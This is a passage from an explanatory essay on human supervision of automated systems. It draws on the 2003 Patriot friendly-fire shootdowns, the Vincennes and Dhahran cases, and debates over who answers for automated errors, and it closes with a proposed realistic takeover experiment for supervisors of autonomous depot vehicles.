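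The standby rule seems sensible, but it failed because it depended on the director remembering which mode the batteries were in. The order meant something different in automatic mode than in semi-automatic mode. A guard at the depot would make the equivalent mistake by tapping "prepare vehicle" without realising that an earlier shift had set prepared vehicles to drive off.

US Central Command emphasised a different mistake. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. Two matching reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. If each radar has a one in 100 chance of showing a false track, and the causes are unrelated, the chance that both do so at once is one in 10,000. If the same interference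 affects both, it could be nearly one in 100. The crews had no easy way to tell whether their radars shared a source of error.

### How the inquiries assigned causes

Central Command blamed the Tornado's failed transponder. It found that the battery's crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement and had not been negligent, and nobody faced charges or discipline, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The RAF inquiry agreed about the transponder and the crew's compliance with the rules, but it found a much wider set of causes. Its eight contributory factors included the computer's criteria, the rules of engagement themselves, the crew's training, the missing codes and the planned air routes. People far from the battery had decided most of these before the Tornado took off.

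The Defense Science Board looked at the whole system and found three shortfalls. The encrypted identification system performed very poorly, as it already had in training exercises. Air defence units shared too little information. Patriot's operating method was largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That method would suit a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war.

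The Board's figures show how poor the match was. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriot had only nine real missiles to engage, so two of its 11 engagements, about 18%, were against friends. Had Iraq fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2% of engagements. A supervisor who is told how rarely the software misclassifies an aircraft will trust it far too much when it reports a missile.

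The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, but Hawley's experience suggests that this is hard to achieve. The automatic mode gave crews few points at which to influence an engagement, and after the 1991 Gulf War the Army had reduced their experience and training. A general described their job to Army researchers as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." The Army has since taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but similar mistakes occurred in later tests when events departed from the script. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated.

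After the second loss, the Air Force, which had operational control over the batteries, took away their authority to fire without its permission. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission first, so the decision largely removed Patriot from the war, but luckily there were no more missiles to intercept.

Hands-on control doesn't guarantee correct identification either. In March 2026, during the US war against Iran, friendly fire brought down three American F-15Es, and people familiar with the matter blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*. All six crew survived. If that early account is right, a pilot at the controls made much the same error as the Patriot crews.

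### When the machine acts and a person answers

Amy Pritchett, Karen Feigh and their colleagues, who study how to divide work in aircraft cockpits, describe the underlying problem as a mismatch between authority and responsibility, in which a machine has authority to carry out a task but a person remains responsible for the outcome. The person then has to monitor the machine, a new task that designers can easily overlook. If the depot guard needs 30 seconds to choose a route and 20 to check one the software has chosen, automating the choice saves only 10 seconds, because the guard is still responsible for the route and has to check it. It would save the full 30 only if the guard stopped checking, and the guard would then be responsible in name only.

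When an operator controls a vehicle directly, authority and responsibility usually match, because the person responsible for the driving is also doing it. They no longer match when assistance software overrides the stick, or when a delayed video feed hides a pedestrian. Responsibility is much less clear once an investigator has to determine whether the operator or the software turned the vehicle.

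The mismatch is widest for supervisors because the machine does nearly everything. A stop button narrows it only if the supervisor has time to use it. Hawley says that US air defence systems have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody has clearly defined. He says officials treat it as met by little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Officials could interpret the "appropriate levels" of judgment in Directive 3000.09 just as loosely.

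For a collaborator, the mismatch between control and responsibility can arise within a single decision. Suppose the guard identifies the warm shape as a deer, and it turns out to be a burglar. The guard will probably be held responsible for the mistake, but the aircraft's software chose the height and angle of the picture. A fair arrangement would let the guard reply "can't tell" and order a second pass, without counting that reply as a failure to answer.

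A mismatch can also arise between people when a third party sets the rules. The Patriot crew answered for shots that depended on criteria they hadn't written, and an officer on an Aegis ship may answer for a doctrine statement the captain approved before the watch began. The guard is in the same position if the security manager sets the vehicle's speed at the gate. The two ways to fix this are to give the person on duty the power to change the rule or to make whoever wrote it answer for the results.

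The report by Draper and colleagues instead suggests that future automation would take on more responsibility at the supervisory level, though "not necessarily authority". This makes sense if responsibility means having a job to do. It can't mean being answerable, because nobody can discipline or sue a flight program. A person or an organisation would still have to answer for what the program did.

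### Supervisor, commander or designer?

The argument for blaming the supervisor is that they were the last person who could have prevented the harm. Holding them responsible gives them a reason to stay alert and gives the victims a specific person to hold accountable. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on these grounds, because it decided there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Central Command's spokeswoman told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts could be true if someone overruled the board, but neither explains what happened to its recommendation. A 2004 news report, reposted by NBC News Clone as *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, adds that soldiers had violated the procedures for obtaining launch status.

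Hawley thought the reprimand was unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. White's father, an Air Force veteran, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible." He also said that the missiles destroyed the aircraft less than ten seconds after launch, which supports Hawley's view. In that time the director would have had to notice that an order to prepare had caused a launch, realise that the track was false, and get the missiles aborted. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely controlled, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

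Commanders have more time and more choices. They decide which mode to use, how to train crews and whether to deploy a battery before its radios arrive. Hawley puts most of the fault with them, and had warned the Army's system and training developers in 1992 about relying on automatic mode. But the alternatives were also dangerous. Semi-automatic mode was too slow for ballistic missiles, which the allies feared might carry chemical warheads, and a commander who held back could have lost far more than three people. The missile threat is a good excuse for using automatic mode, but it did not require teaching crews to trust that mode without question.

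*Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) traces such accidents to contractors and the officials who buy from them, often decades earlier. The developers of Patriot's software put off getting most feedback from soldiers until development was nearly complete, too late to change the basic design. Sometimes designers already know about a fault. In 1991 a timing error stopped a Patriot from intercepting a Scud missile that killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a fix, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect anyone to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

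Another of Ding's cases is the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The ship's computer correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. The display had no indicator to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare its altitude at different times, either in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience, had pressed for such an indicator in the 1970s. The Defense Department's 153-page official investigation report refers to the captain more than 70 times and never mentions the company that built the system.

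Jaffe's managers had reasons for refusing, however. Display space was short, extra information might overload the crew, and the radar couldn't always measure changes in height well. They also said the Navy had never asked for it. A designer can't foresee every use of a system, and users sometimes ignore the limits they are given. When Patriot first entered service, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. The case against designers is convincing where they knew about a fault, as at Dhahran, or never let users try the system in time, but weaker where the buyer turned down a safer design or a commander disregarded a warning.

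The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it might be unfair to hold any of these people responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon does. The Patriot cases don't seem to support going that far, since investigators found plenty of human decisions to criticise, though they had more trouble finding one person whose decision explained the death. But responsibility need not fall entirely on one person. A government can compensate a family without proving anyone negligent, and a contractor can be made to fix a display that broke no rule. Punishment should be reserved for someone who had a fair chance to act differently, and researchers can measure whether a supervisor had that chance.

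### A realistic takeover test

Most experiments make taking over too easy because failures come every few minutes and people expect them. A real machine may work for months without failing. If the depot's vehicles make six trips a night and fail once in 1,000 trips, the guard will see a failure about once every 167 nights. A laboratory can't keep people that long, but it can give each person a single failure, without warning, hours into an ordinary shift. Researchers would learn much less from a second failure, because by then the person would be watching for it.

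The vehicles should move at their real speeds and be controlled over a link with realistic delays, and the guard should have the usual number of vehicles, false alarms and phone calls. The researchers should time the four steps separately, because a louder alarm won't help people who notice the fault quickly but take too long to understand it. They should also count needless takeovers, since a crew that refused every shot would never hit friendly forces but would let every missile through. Some participants should return after several months of supervising so the researchers can measure how much skill they have lost, and a comparison group should drive by hand throughout.

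Suppose 60 people take the test and 45 of them, or 75%, stop the vehicle in time, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The depot could count the guard as a useful extra safeguard, but would still need a slower speed limit or a second obstacle sensor for the other quarter of cases. If only five succeeded, the manager would not be justified in listing the guard as a safeguard or blaming one who failed. If 58 succeeded, a guard who failed while watching a film would find it hard to blame the software.
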